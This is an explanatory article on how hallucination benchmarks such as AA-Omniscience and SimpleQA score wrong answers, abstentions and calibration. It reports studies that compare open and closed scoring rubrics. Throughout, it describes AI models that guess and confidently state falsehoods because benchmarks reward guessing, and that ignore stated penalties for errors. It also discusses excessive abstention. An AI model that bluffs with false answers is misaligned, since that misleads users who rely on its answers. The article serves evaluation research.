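The Omniscience Index, which Artificial Analysis now calls the net score, runs from −100 to 100. Partly correct answers and abstentions score zero but still count toward the total number of questions.

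When the benchmark launched in 2025, GPT-5 at a high reasoning setting and xAI's Grok 4 were the most accurate models, with 39% each. But GPT-5 answered about 49% of the questions wrong, for a net score of around −10, while Grok 4 answered about 39% wrong, for a net score of around 0. Only three of the 36 models had a net score above zero. Claude 4.1 Opus had the best, 4.8, although it answered only 36% of the questions correctly.

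A program that replied "I don't know" to every question would have scored 0 and come fourth, which Jackson and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. The score is calculated correctly. Most of the models gave more wrong answers than right ones, which at L = 1 puts them below 0. The questions were deliberately difficult, though, and a program that never answered would do badly on everyday ones.

Jackson and colleagues suggest that a future version could deduct half a point for a wrong answer, which would lower the confidence threshold for answering from 50% to 33%. A model that answered everything and got half of it right would then score 25 instead of 0. More models would score above zero, but a model that never answered would still score 0 and rank above any model that lost more points on wrong answers than it gained on correct ones.

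Reporting coverage, the share of questions that a model attempts, addresses the problem more directly. A net score of 0 can come from a model that answers every question and gets half of them right, or from one that answers none, but the first has 100% coverage and the second has 0%. In the SimpleQA example, coverage was 36.8% for GPT-5-mini and 97.4% for o4-mini. When AA-Omniscience launched, the two lowest coverage figures were 42% and 65%, so no developer had come close to winning by having its model decline to answer.

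Low coverage isn't always a serious fault. Jackson and colleagues note that a model with limited knowledge may work well with a search engine if it tends to abstain when it lacks the answer, because it can then look the answer up. Their example is Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model that answered only 16% of the questions correctly but gave wrong answers to only about 22%. Abstentions are a bigger problem when the model has no search engine and the user has no other source.

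SimpleQA's F-score is another way to combine correct answers and coverage. It is the harmonic mean of accuracy and the share of attempted questions that the model gets right. A harmonic mean is a kind of average that stays low if either number is low. GPT-5-mini has an accuracy of 16.0% and gets 43.5% of attempted questions right, so its F-score is 23.4%. For o4-mini, the figures are 20.6% and 21.1%, and the F-score is 20.9%. GPT-5-mini scores higher, but by much less than under net score. A model that never answers gets 0, the lowest possible F-score, so it can't outrank models that answer some questions correctly.

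The F-score still rewards a good deal of guessing. It equals twice the number of correct answers divided by the sum of the number of questions and the number of attempts. One more attempt, with probability p of being right, adds 2p to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator, which raises the score if p is more than half the current F-score. The F-score therefore rewards guessing most in low-scoring models. GPT-5-mini would gain from any guess with a better than 12% chance of being right, whereas a model with an F-score of 90% would need a better than 45% chance. Because this threshold can never exceed 50%, the F-score is a poor choice for medicine or law, where a wrong answer may do much more harm than a correct one does good.

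### Confidence: risk-coverage curves and calibration error

Coverage and accuracy depend partly on how readily a model answers, which a developer can change without adding to the model's knowledge. A risk-coverage curve separates the two. To draw one, an evaluator gets an answer and a confidence level for every question, then sorts the answers from most to least confident. At each point down the list, the evaluator records the coverage so far and the risk, which is the share of answers up to that point that are wrong.

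On a ten-question test, if the model's three most confident answers are all right, the curve passes through 30% coverage and 0% risk. If five of the top six are right, it passes through 60% coverage and 17% risk. If six of all ten are right, it ends at 100% coverage and 40% risk. A model whose confidence was unrelated to its accuracy would have a roughly flat curve, because its confident answers would be wrong as often as its doubtful ones.

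The SimpleQA results give only one pair of coverage and risk figures for each model. GPT-5-mini had 36.8% coverage and 56.5% risk, and o4-mini had 97.4% coverage and 78.9% risk. These figures don't show whether GPT-5-mini is better at recognising what it knows. If o4-mini had withheld its least confident answers until its coverage fell to 36.8%, its risk could have been above or below GPT-5-mini's. GPT-5-mini did make far fewer errors as OpenRouter supplied it, which is what matters to someone using it that way.

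The penalty L determines which point on the curve gives the highest score. A model's average score per question is coverage × (1 − risk × (1 + L)), so at L = 1 the score is positive only if risk is below 50%. GPT-5-mini's risk was 56.5%, so its net score was slightly negative. To get the highest score, a model should answer when its probability of being right is above t and otherwise abstain, as in Chow's rule.

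To follow this rule, a model must accurately estimate its chance of being right. A model is well calibrated if its estimates match how often it is right. Kalai and colleagues compare such a model to a weather forecaster whose 70% forecasts of rain come true about 70% of the time. Poor calibration leads to bad decisions about when to answer. Suppose a benchmark sets L = 3, and a model answers a group of questions because it is 80% sure of each answer. If it is right on only 60% of them, it loses 0.6 points per question on average, although its estimate implied a gain of 0.2.

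Calibration error measures this mismatch. In the usual method, the evaluator groups answers by stated confidence, compares the average confidence in each group with the share of correct answers, and combines the differences into one number. Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 difficult academic questions, reports a calibration error alongside accuracy. When Kalai and colleagues looked at its leaderboard in June 2025, most models were severely overconfident, with calibration errors above 70%, and no model's accuracy reached 30%.

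The creators of Humanity's Last Exam treat a high calibration error as a loose sign of hallucination. Kalai and colleagues disagree, and give two counterexamples:

- A model answers every question wrongly and reports 0% confidence each time. Its confidence matches its results exactly, so its calibration error is 0, although all its answers are false.
- A model answers every question correctly and reports 0% confidence each time. Its calibration error is 100%, although it never hallucinates.

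One could object that the always-wrong model isn't hallucinating either, because it doesn't state its falsehoods confidently. Kalai and colleagues reply that some users ignore warnings about low confidence, and that in many applications it would be better to withhold such answers. To avoid this dispute, suppose a less extreme model reports 30% confidence in every answer and is right 30% of the time. Its calibration error is 0, but seven out of ten answers are wrong and its confidence doesn't help users tell which ones. Calibration error is useful for judging whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right, but counting false answers requires a different measure.

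### Three hallucination rates from the same results

Published "hallucination rates" divide the number of wrong answers by different totals, although the obvious measure is the share of answers that are false. The SimpleQA results can yield three such rates for each model.

| Wrong answers as a share of | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini | What the rate measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 21% | 77% | How often asking a question produces a wrong answer |
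| Questions not answered correctly | 25% | 97% | How often the model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't give the right one |
| Attempted questions | 57% | 79% | How often an answer is wrong when the model gives one |

A company deciding whether to offer GPT-5-mini to its customers might want the 21%, because it estimates how many false statements a thousand similar questions would produce. A customer who has just received an answer needs the 57%, because the questions that GPT-5-mini declined are irrelevant to whether this answer is right. The 25% is more useful to a researcher who wants to know what the model does when it doesn't know the answer.

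The choice of denominator also affects how far apart the models seem. As a share of all questions, o4-mini's rate is nearly four times GPT-5-mini's, but as a share of attempts it is only 1.4 times as high. A developer could truthfully advertise GPT-5-mini's rate as 21% of all questions while a rival just as truthfully put it at 57% of attempts, so neither figure means much without its denominator.

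Kalai and colleagues use all questions as the denominator when they describe incorrect responses as the hallucination rate. Artificial Analysis uses the questions that the model didn't answer correctly:

hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong + partly correct + unanswered)

This formula leaves out the questions the model answered correctly, so a model can't lower its rate simply by getting easy questions right. But the rate can rise when a model improves. For example, a model that gets 50 out of 100 questions right, gets 25 wrong and declines 25 has a rate of 25/50, or 50%. If it then learns the answers to 20 of the questions it declined, it gets 70 right, gets 25 wrong and declines 5. Its rate rises to 25/30, or 83%, although it gives as many false answers as before. Its wrong answers fall from 33% to 26% of attempts.

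Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a similar result for two of Anthropic's models on the first version of AA-Omniscience. Claude Fable 5.1 was more accurate than Claude Fable 5, at 67.2% against 65.4%, but had a higher hallucination rate, at 72.6% against 63.6%. Multiplying each hallucination rate by the share of questions the model failed to answer correctly shows that Fable 5.1 gave wrong answers to about 23.8% of all questions and Fable 5 to about 22.0%. The nine-point increase in hallucination rate therefore came with an increase of only about 1.8 points in wrong answers. This cancelled out the gain in correct answers, and the two models had the same net score.

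A model can also get a low hallucination rate while being able to answer very few questions correctly. In OpenAI's example, a small model with no ability in Māori can easily decline a question in Māori, while a model with some ability has to estimate whether it can answer correctly. If the small model declined every such question, its hallucination rate on them would be 0% under Artificial Analysis' formula. Declining would be good behaviour, but the model still wouldn't be a useful source of answers.

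### AA-Omniscience results in late 2026

Both effects show up in the current results. In early December 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, at its highest reasoning setting, first on both net score (67) and accuracy (79%). Two lower settings of the same model came next on both. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rates, at 4% each. LFM3-1.7B, a model small enough to run on a phone, had the third lowest, at 8%.

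The difference between Fable 5.2's accuracy (79%) and its net score (67) means that it answered about 12% of the questions incorrectly. It failed to answer about 21% of the questions correctly, so its hallucination rate was about 12/21, or 57%. Because Artificial Analysis rounds the published scores, the true rate could be anywhere from 51% to 63%. However, only about 13% of the answers Fable 5.2 gave were wrong.

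Artificial Analysis describes its hallucination rate as how often a model answers incorrectly when it should have refused or admitted to not knowing. That wording is too harsh on Fable 5.2. With a penalty of 1 for wrong answers, a model should answer whenever it is more than 50% sure, and some of those answers will be wrong. Fable 5.2 was right on about 87% of its attempts, so many of its errors may have been reasonable guesses. A risk-coverage curve could show how many of its answers had less than a 50% chance of being right.

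Gemini 4 Carbon was much more cautious. Voss puts its hallucination rate at 4.2% and says this was the lowest among models that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly. If so, Carbon declined or got wrong at most 55% of the questions, and its wrong answers made up no more than about 2.3% of the whole test. Its accuracy can't have been much above 65%, or its net score would have put it among the top three.

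Voss also writes that Carbon "hallucinates 4.2% of the time", but the 4.2% is a share of the questions that Carbon didn't answer correctly. The share of all questions was about half that or less. The same mistake would be more misleading for Fable 5.2, which was wrong on 12% of all questions but would be described as hallucinating 57% of the time.

The better model depends on the penalty. Fable 5.2 gives many more correct answers and scores higher at L = 1. Carbon makes so few errors that it would overtake Fable 5.2 at some penalty between 1 and 4, depending on Carbon's exact accuracy. Fable 5.2 would probably suit someone writing a pub quiz, while a pharmacist checking doses without a reference book might well prefer Carbon.

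Fable 5.2's scores are labelled "Default Fallback", which complicates the comparison. Artificial Analysis (2026) explained the term when it tested the earlier Fable 5, which could pass messages flagged as a safety risk to another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.8. This happened in about 8% of tasks across Artificial Analysis' benchmarks, mostly on scientific questions. If Fable 5.2 works the same way, its score partly reflects another model's knowledge. Without the fallback, some flagged questions might have ended in policy refusals, which AA-Omniscience's grader would count as unanswered.

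Artificial Analysis also uses these results in its Intelligence Index, an overall ranking of models based on nine benchmarks. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of the index, and the non-hallucination rate (100% minus the hallucination rate) makes up another 5%. The index doesn't include the net score.

This combination can penalise a model for giving a correct answer. Suppose Fable 5.2 got 79% of questions right and 12% wrong. Accuracy would add 7.9 points to its index and the non-hallucination rate about 2.14, for a total of 10.04. If it then correctly answered another 1% of the questions, all previously declined, its accuracy would add 8.0 points. But its hallucination rate would rise from 57% to 60%, so the non-hallucination rate would add only 2.0 points, and the total would fall slightly, to 10.0. The same improvement would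 raise the net score by one point.

Scores from versions 1 and 1.1 of AA-Omniscience aren't directly comparable. Artificial Analysis cut the test from 6,000 questions to 3,000, partly by removing questions that had become so easy that they no longer distinguished between models. It also removed the 600 questions it had published, added new ones, and corrected or clarified others. It replaced the grader, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, which may classify the same reply differently. Most models score lower on version 1.1, which Artificial Analysis attributes to the new set of questions.

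Fable 5.1's figures on version 1 give a net score of about 43, and Fable 5.2 scored 67 on version 1.1. Because the benchmark versions differ, the 24-point difference doesn't measure how much Anthropic improved in those few months. The real improvement may be larger, since version 1.1 is harder for most models, but measuring it would require running both models on the same questions with the same grader.

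## Telling the model how it will be scored

Whether an uncertain answer is worth giving depends on the error penalty, and a model that isn't told the penalty has to guess it. Some evaluators show the model only the question and apply the penalty afterwards. Others tell it in general terms that abstaining is better than being wrong, or state the exact scoring rule. This choice changes what the score measures and can shift it by 20 points.

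### What the model reads before it answers

SimpleQA prompts normally contain only the question, with no instruction about scoring. An evaluator can still deduct points for wrong answers, but the deduction can't affect how the model responds.

AA-Omniscience instructs the model to give just the answer, and to make clear if it doesn't know or needs more context, because "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer". Jackson and colleagues describe this as telling the model to answer only if it is confident, but the prompt doesn't mention confidence or the number of points deducted for an error. The main index deducts one point, so a model should answer whenever it is more than 50% sure, but it could reasonably take the instruction to require much more certainty.

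Suppose two models would give the same answers to 100 questions, with the same accurate confidence estimates: 95% for 40 answers, 70% for 30 and 20% for 30. One model answers only when its confidence is above 50%. It gets about 59 right and 11 wrong, for a net score of 48. The other answers only when its confidence is above 90%. It gets about 38 right and 2 wrong, for a net score of 36. The 12-point gap comes entirely from how each model interpreted a vague instruction.

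Kalai and colleagues want evaluators to tell the model how they will score its answers. They call a question "open rubric" if the test-taker can tell how errors and abstentions count, and "closed rubric" if not. For the net score, evaluators could state in the prompt that "correct answers receive 1 and incorrect answers receive −1", so the model should abstain if it is less than 50% likely to be right. For plain accuracy, they could state that "only fully correct answers receive credit (so make your best guess if unsure)". By this definition, AA-Omniscience has a closed rubric because a test-taker couldn't work out the penalty from its prompt.

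In their main experiment, Kalai and colleagues stated the rule as a reward for abstaining instead of a penalty for errors. They consider this wording easier to understand. A small trial with penalties suggested similar results.

### An experiment with four models

Kalai and colleagues wanted to know whether a developer who goes by benchmark scores would adopt a technique that reduces hallucinations. In the simple technique they chose, which they call a mitigation, the model answers the question twice, independently, and then judges whether the answers are consistent. If they are, the system returns the first answer. Otherwise it returns "I don't know". The hope is that a model will repeat a fact it knows but make up something different each time when it doesn't know the answer.

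In February 2026 Kalai and colleagues ran the 4,326 SimpleQA questions on Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. For the closed rubric, the models saw only the questions, and the researchers scored the same answers with penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. For the open rubric, the researchers added the rule to every question and collected new answers for each penalty. They used default settings and did not try to equalise costs, so the results are better for comparing each model with and without the mitigation than for comparing the models with each other.

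This also makes a discrepancy over one of the model names matter less. The paper names the OpenAI model as GPT-5, but a copy of the notes published with the code, *Reproducing the experiments for the paper "Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivises hallucinations"*, lists GPT-5.2. Both give a total cost of $2,778.56, so they seem to describe the same run.

The table shows the scores for penalties of 0 and 1, in points per 100 questions. All the differences between a model's scores with and without the mitigation are statistically significant.

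| Model | Mitigation | Closed, L = 0 | Closed, L = 1 | Open, L = 0 | Open, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | No | 71 | 43 | 71 | 46 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Yes | 61 | 52 | 73 | 55 |
| GPT-5 | No | 49 | 5 | 50 | 18 |
| GPT-5 | Yes | 42 | 28 | 51 | 30 |
| Grok 4 | No | 49 | 2 | 49 | 22 |
| Grok 4 | Yes | 36 | 21 | 51 | 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | No | 37 | 7 | 46 | 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Yes | 34 | 14 | 47 | 17 |

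With a closed rubric and no penalty, the score is ordinary accuracy. The mitigation lowered accuracy for all four models, so a developer who judged the mitigation by accuracy would reject it. But with a penalty of L = 1, it raised all four scores, although nobody had told the models about the penalty.

The closed-rubric scores also show how large the penalty for a wrong answer must be before the mitigation raises a model's score. A model's score at L = 0 minus its score at L = 1 is its number of wrong answers. For Gemini 3 Pro, the mitigation reduced that number from 28 to 9 per 100 questions. The next table compares the wrong answers that the mitigation prevented with the correct ones it lost.

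| Model | Correct answers lost | Wrong answers avoided | Penalty at which the mitigation breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10 | 19 | 0.5 |
| GPT-5 | 7 | 30 | 0.2 |
| Grok 4 | 13 | 32 | 0.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3 | 10 | 0.3 |

An unannounced penalty of a little over half a point would therefore have been enough to reward the mitigation in all four models. The models didn't need to be told the rule, because the mitigation abstains whenever the two answers disagree, regardless of the penalty for an error. At L = 3, Gemini's closed-rubric score would rise from about −13 to 34. To encourage developers to adopt a technique like this one, a benchmark has to penalise errors, whether or not it announces the penalty.

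### What stating the rule adds

With the open rubric, the mitigation raised accuracy at L = 0 by one or two points instead of lowering it. But Kalai and colleagues had also changed the mitigation for that setting. Because the L = 0 prompt tells the model never to abstain, they had the model pick the better of its two answers when the two disagreed, instead of returning "I don't know". The original version could not have raised accuracy under any rubric, because it only replaces answers with abstentions, which score zero.

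The advantage of an open rubric in this experiment is that the developer doesn't have to give up accuracy to get abstentions. When the prompt states the rule, one system can guess on an accuracy test and abstain on a test that penalises errors. Having the model pick the better of two answers would probably raise accuracy under a closed rubric too, but that system would no longer abstain, so it would do worse on any test with a high enough penalty.

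Stating the rule also helped models that had no mitigation. At L = 1, Grok 4 went from 2 points to 22, GPT-5 from 5 to 18, Claude Opus 4.5 from 7 to 14 and Gemini 3 Pro from 43 to 46. Models that already had the mitigation gained only 2 to 5 points. It isn't clear how much of the improvement came from stating the exact rule, because Kalai and colleagues didn't test a general instruction like AA-Omniscience's. Merely encouraging the models to abstain might have helped nearly as much.

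Kalai and colleagues report that the models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, in all cases but one, but still answered far too often. Without the mitigation, all four models scored below zero at L = 3 and L = 9, so each would have done better by declining every question. A negative score means that more than 25% of the answers a model gave were wrong at L = 3, and more than 10% at L = 9.

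Kalai and colleagues call this overconfidence and see detecting it as another use for open rubrics. A model that gets a negative score under a closed rubric may have answered as if the penalty were lower. An open rubric rules out that explanation, but it doesn't separate a model that overestimates its chances from one that estimates them fairly accurately and answers anyway. Kirichenko and colleagues found that reasoning models often express doubt in their working and then give a definite answer, which suggests that the second kind exists.

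### Telling a cautious model to guess

Kalai and colleagues also gave the L = 0 instruction to GPT-5-mini and o4-mini, the two OpenAI models whose closed-rubric results differed sharply. Once told to guess, GPT-5-mini rose from 16.0% correct to 21.8% and overtook o4-mini, which fell from 20.6% to 20.2%. So o4-mini had led earlier because it guessed more often, and it seems to have slightly less knowledge than GPT-5-mini.

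The instruction hardly affected o4-mini, which already answered nearly every question. GPT-5-mini's share of unanswered questions fell from 63.2% to 1.5%. Its correct answers rose by 5.8 percentage points and its wrong answers by 55.9, from 20.8% to 76.7%. If its results on the other questions stayed the same, it correctly answered only about 9% of the questions it had previously declined.

This comparison tests whether a model abstains too much, which KGHaluBench's abstention rates can't show alone. GPT-5-mini left nearly two-thirds of the questions unanswered, but answering them would have raised its score only if the penalty for a wrong answer was below about 0.1. Abstaining that often would have been a serious fault if it could have answered 60% of them correctly.

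### Models that ignore the stated penalty

Stating the scoring rule helps only if the model acts on it, and an earlier study found that many didn't. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) told 11 leading models that they would lose 1, 5, 25 or 100 points for a wrong answer, allowed them to abstain, and asked them to maximise their expected score. The questions came from GSM8K (school mathematics), MedQA (medical exams) and GPQA (graduate-level science).

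The models typically abstained on less than 1% of the questions and got more than 10% wrong. Changing the stated penalty, L, made little difference to either figure. At L = 1, answering almost everything may have been sensible, since a model that is right 90% of the time will seldom be less than 50% sure. At L = 100, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure. A model that answered everything and got 90% right would score −910 points per 100 questions, against 0 for never answering. Reasoning models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro did no better than the others, and some models became less accurate as the penalty rose.

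Both studies found that models abstain too little when errors are heavily penalized. They differ on whether models respond to the stated rule at all. The difference may arise partly because Kalai and colleagues tested some newer models, but the type of question probably matters too. A model may have some ability to detect that an obscure vice-president's dates were not in its training data. On a mathematics problem, it works through steps that each look right, so it may assign high confidence to a wrong answer. Neither study ran the same models on both kinds of question, so this remains a guess.

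Mohamadi and colleagues conclude that a prompt can't undo training that rewards abstaining no more than a wrong answer, so they trained small models with a penalty for errors. On competition mathematics problems, raising the penalty from 0 to 10 cut wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.75% and increased abstentions from almost none to 34%.

Each of those models had learned one fixed penalty, but an open rubric calls for a model that adjusts to whatever penalty the prompt states. Mohamadi and colleagues tried to train such a model by varying the penalty from 0 to 10 and stating it in the prompt. The model abstained more when the stated penalty was higher, but its abstention rate varied by only 8 percentage points, compared with 34 across the separately trained models. It even did slightly worse than a model trained on the average penalty, 3.6. This was a small model, and a large developer might get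 a much better result. Still, the experiment suggests that a model can learn to abstain without learning to adjust to the stated penalty.

These results are evidence against the idea that adding a sentence to the prompt will stop models from guessing. They count less against testing with open rubrics, because Mohamadi and colleagues used one to find the weakness. If they had kept the penalties secret, the same flat abstention rates would have been unremarkable, because models can't adjust to penalties they haven't seen.

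### Scoring products without telling them the rule

Some evaluators deliberately don't tell the model how it will be scored. In *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026) tested three commercial retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) products, which search a customer's documents and answer from what they find. The products came from OpenAI, Google and CustomGPT.ai, the company where all three researchers work. A correct answer earned 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −4, so answering raised the expected score only above 80% confidence. The researchers didn't tell the products the scoring rule because they wanted to measure how often each one abstains as sold.

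Do Rosario and colleagues asked each of the 1,000 questions in SimpleQA Verified three times and gave every product the same 1,000 documents, one per question. For 18 questions, the document turned out not to contain the answer. The researchers kept these questions to test whether products would decline, as a product that is supposed to answer from the documents should. In the penalised score, they counted any answer to these questions as an error, even if it was true.

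| Product | Accuracy | Abstained | Answered when the documents lacked the answer | Score per 100 questions at L = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 94.8% | 3.3% | 22.2% | 86.2 |
| Google | 96.8% | 0.2% | 98.1% | 79.3 |
| CustomGPT.ai | 86.6% | 11.1% | 16.7% | 76.7 |

Google's product had the highest accuracy, but OpenAI's came first at every penalty the researchers tried, from 1 to 9. At L = 4, OpenAI's lead over Google narrowly missed their threshold for statistical significance. When the products answered, they were correct 97% to 98% of the time, but they differed widely in how often they declined to answer. A test that ignored abstention would not have shown this.

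CustomGPT.ai's product was third at L = 4 but overtook Google's at L = 9, by 64.5 points to 58.8. It overtook Google's only because of the rule about missing documents. Google's product answered 53 of the 54 trap attempts, and 33 of those answers were true. Counting them as correct would raise its score at L = 9 to about 70, and CustomGPT.ai's to only about 66. The rule is defensible for a product that customers buy to answer from their own files, but it favours products that decline, and the researchers' employer sells such a product. The researchers disclose the conflict and have published the logs, so others can rescore the answers without the rule.

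The study also didn't test the products purely as sold, because Do Rosario and colleagues told OpenAI's and Google's products to rely on the documents and gave them wording for declining to answer. CustomGPT.ai's platform doesn't accept such a message with each request, so its product never received that wording, yet it still declined most often. An evaluator who hides the scoring rule still has to decide what else to put in the prompt, and that choice can affect abstention too.

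### Choosing between an open and a closed rubric

Models can be compared more fairly when the prompt states the penalty for a wrong answer. If the penalty is hidden, a model can lose points because it treats errors as more or less serious than the evaluator does. Kalai and colleagues point out that an overconfident or underconfident model may then outscore one that expresses its uncertainty appropriately. Stating the penalty gives every model the same confidence threshold for answering, and the evaluator can change that threshold to see whether a model adjusts.

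Kalai and colleagues acknowledge the drawback that users rarely state a threshold. Someone who asks a chatbot about a drug interaction doesn't add that a wrong answer loses nine points. GPT-5-mini was wrong on 20.8% of SimpleQA questions without an instruction and on 76.7% when told to guess. The first figure is a better estimate of the error rate that person would see on similarly difficult questions. A model could also get full marks on an open-rubric test by learning to abstain perfectly whenever a prompt mentions points, yet still bluff in ordinary conversation.

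Closed rubrics can also test whether a model recognises when an error would be serious. Without being told, a careful person would want to be surer of a lift's weight limit than of an acronym's meaning before answering. An evaluator could set a hidden penalty for each question according to the harm a wrong answer would do. Kalai and colleagues consider this possible but difficult, because someone has to put numbers on the harms. An open rubric avoids this problem by stating the penalty, so it can't show whether the model would have judged the stakes correctly itself.

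The better choice depends partly on who will write the prompt. A company that builds a service on a model usually gives it standing instructions, which can include a confidence threshold. For example, a hospital could tell its assistant to answer only if it is at least 95% sure. The hospital would then want open-rubric results at a penalty of 19 to see whether the model complies. Closed-rubric results are more informative for a general chatbot that people use without such instructions.

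Evaluators can publish both open-rubric and closed-rubric results. The closed-rubric results cost less because the model never sees the penalty, so evaluators can score one set of answers at every penalty. An open rubric needs a new set of answers for each penalty, which is expensive with leading models. Evaluators on a small budget could run the closed rubric once and add two open-rubric runs, one at L = 0 to see what the model gets right when it guesses, and one at a high penalty to see whether it stops guessing.

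## The case for changing mainstream benchmarks, and the objections

Kalai and colleagues want mainstream benchmarks to deduct points for wrong answers and to state the deduction in every question. They argue that pretraining makes models produce falsehoods about facts that follow no pattern. Later training can remove many of these falsehoods, but the most influential benchmarks reward guessing. They think separate hallucination tests have too little influence to offset this, so the main benchmarks have to change. They prove the claim about pretraining as a theorem and base the claim about rewarding guesses on a survey of ten benchmarks. Their claim about the influence of separate tests is a conjecture about how developers choose between models, and the paper has no data on those choices.

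### Why pretraining produces errors

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. The result is a base model, which developers then train further to make a chatbot. Kalai and colleagues show that a base model will generally produce some false statements even if its training text contains none. They do this by comparing the task of writing true statements with the easier task of recognising them.

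Imagine a test in which half the statements come from the training text, and so are true, while the other half are false statements picked at random. Any language model can be used to take this test. It accepts a statement if it gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible false statements, and otherwise rejects it. The theorem is:

share of generated statements that are false ≥ 2 × share misclassified − |V|/|E| − δ

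Here |V| is the number of valid statements, which is tiny compared with |E| for facts like birthdays, where each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The last term, δ, measures poor calibration as the gap between how often the model produces statements above the 1/|E| cut-off and how often the training text contains them.

The factor of 2 comes from the two ways of failing the test. Each false statement that the model wrongly accepts makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model generates it with a probability above 1/|E|, more than twice that share. The model wrongly rejects true statements when it assigns them a low probability. A calibrated model generates low-probability statements about as often as they occur in the training text, and most of those it generates will be false because false ones are far more numerous.

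If the training text never mentions someone's birthday, 29 August looks as likely as 21 August. The model then misclassifies about half the statements on that birthday, and doubling this gives an error rate near 100%. Spelling follows patterns, so a good model can tell "Greetings" from "Greatings", and the theorem allows an error rate near zero.

The theorem holds for any base model, but it is weak if δ is large. Kalai and colleagues argue that δ should be small because a model with a large δ could improve its predictions just by scaling some probabilities up or down, which training should already have done. Their 2025 OpenAI preprint supports this with data on GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after further training.

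### The share of facts seen once

A second theorem estimates how often a base model will make up arbitrary facts such as birthdays. It uses Alan Turing's method for estimating how much of a population a sample has missed. If 20% of the items in a sample appear exactly once, the chance that the next item will be new is about 20%. Likewise, if 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a calibrated base model should hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthday facts. The theorem predicts no such errors for country capitals, because they appear many times.

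For birthdays, the full bound is:

hallucination rate ≥ s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where s is the share seen once and N is the number of training examples. The correction for sample size matters unless N is very large. With s = 20% and δ = 0, the bound is about 8% for a million examples and 18% for a hundred million.

The once-seen facts indicate how many others the text left out. Kalai and colleagues don't claim that models get the once-seen facts themselves wrong. In their proof, they construct a model that memorises every fact it has seen, even once, and picks at random when it answers about anyone else. Its error rate almost matches the bound. Adding "I don't know" to the training text doesn't solve the problem, because a calibrated model would abstain only as often as that answer appears in the text and make up the remaining answers.

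None of this makes hallucination inevitable in a finished chatbot. The preprint describes a system that answers questions using a calculator and a database of questions and answers, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. This system never hallucinates, but it is a poor model of its training text. The theorems also don't cover every hallucination. Books and papers are usually mentioned many times, so few should count as once-seen facts, yet models have often invented references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that neural networks store titles less reliably than databases do, which is plausible, but they don't prove it.

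Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the prediction on small models. They first trained very simple models, which choose each item based only on the one before it, on 10,000 statements about films. By repeating some facts more than others, they varied the share seen only once from 0% to 100%. Hallucination rose with that share, as the theorem predicts, but only to about half its level, increasing roughly in a straight line from about 0% to about 50%. The theorem allows this gap because its bound weakens as calibration worsens, and calibration worsened as the share rose. The "20% seen once, 20% hallucinated" rule of thumb can therefore overstate hallucination in real models, which are never perfectly calibrated.

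Miao and Kearns then trained versions of two older language models, T5 and GPT-2, on invented biographies, and again found less hallucination when fewer facts appeared only once. They also deliberately made calibration worse by repeating some training examples. In a small T5 model, repeating 5% of the examples ten times near the end of training cut hallucination by about 40% without reducing accuracy, although accuracy would have kept improving if they had not repeated any. In GPT-2, whose design is closer to that of current chatbots, late repetition increased hallucination and early repetition reduced it by only 8–10%.

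This is good evidence for the link between rare facts and hallucination in small models on artificial data, but it is less independent than it looks. PNAS, which published the study in February 2026, lists the reviewers as A.K. of OpenAI and S.S.V. of Georgia Tech. Those initials and employers match two of the people who wrote the theory being tested.

### Ten benchmarks and their successors

Kalai and colleagues looked at four leaderboards in June 2025 to find out how influential benchmarks treat abstention. HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard combine existing tests, while SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) each cover a single benchmark. Together, the four leaderboards use ten benchmarks.

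| Benchmark | What earns credit | Credit for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA, MMLU-Pro, MuSR | The right option in a multiple-choice question | None |
| BBH | The right option or an exact match | None |
| HLE | The right option or an answer equivalent to the reference | None |
| Omni-MATH, MATH (level 5) | An answer equivalent to the reference | None |
| IFEval | Following instructions about format | None |
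| SWE-bench | Code that passes tests | None |
| WildBench | A grade from a model on a ten-point scale | Partial |

Even WildBench may favour guessing. Its instructions give 3 or 4 points to a reply that doesn't meaningfully help the user, and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with some factual errors or hallucinations. "I don't know" could therefore score lower than a made-up answer.

The survey seems right about these scoring rules, which anyone can check, but the ten benchmarks don't all encourage hallucination equally. An IFEval task may require a summary of over 300 words without commas, and it is hard to see what a model would gain there by admitting ignorance. GPQA's science questions are a much better example of the problem, because a model that doesn't know the answer can still pick an option. The survey's findings also depend on which leaderboards count as influential. HELM has other tests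 in which "I don't know" is the correct answer, such as questions about who planted a bomb where a guess would rely on prejudice, but they aren't on the leaderboard it features first.

The benchmarks mattered to developers in 2025, when Google and OpenAI both published their models' results on GPQA, MMLU, SWE-bench and HLE. Many have since become less prominent because the best models score too high on them. In January 2026, Artificial Analysis dropped MMLU-Pro from its Intelligence Index, along with two other tests that, according to VentureBeat, AI companies had long cited in their marketing. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* reports that Gemini 3 Pro had reached 90.1% on MMLU-Pro. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed GPQA Diamond, the version of GPQA that it used, for the same reason. None of the ten is in the current index in its original form, though a refined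 version of HLE is.

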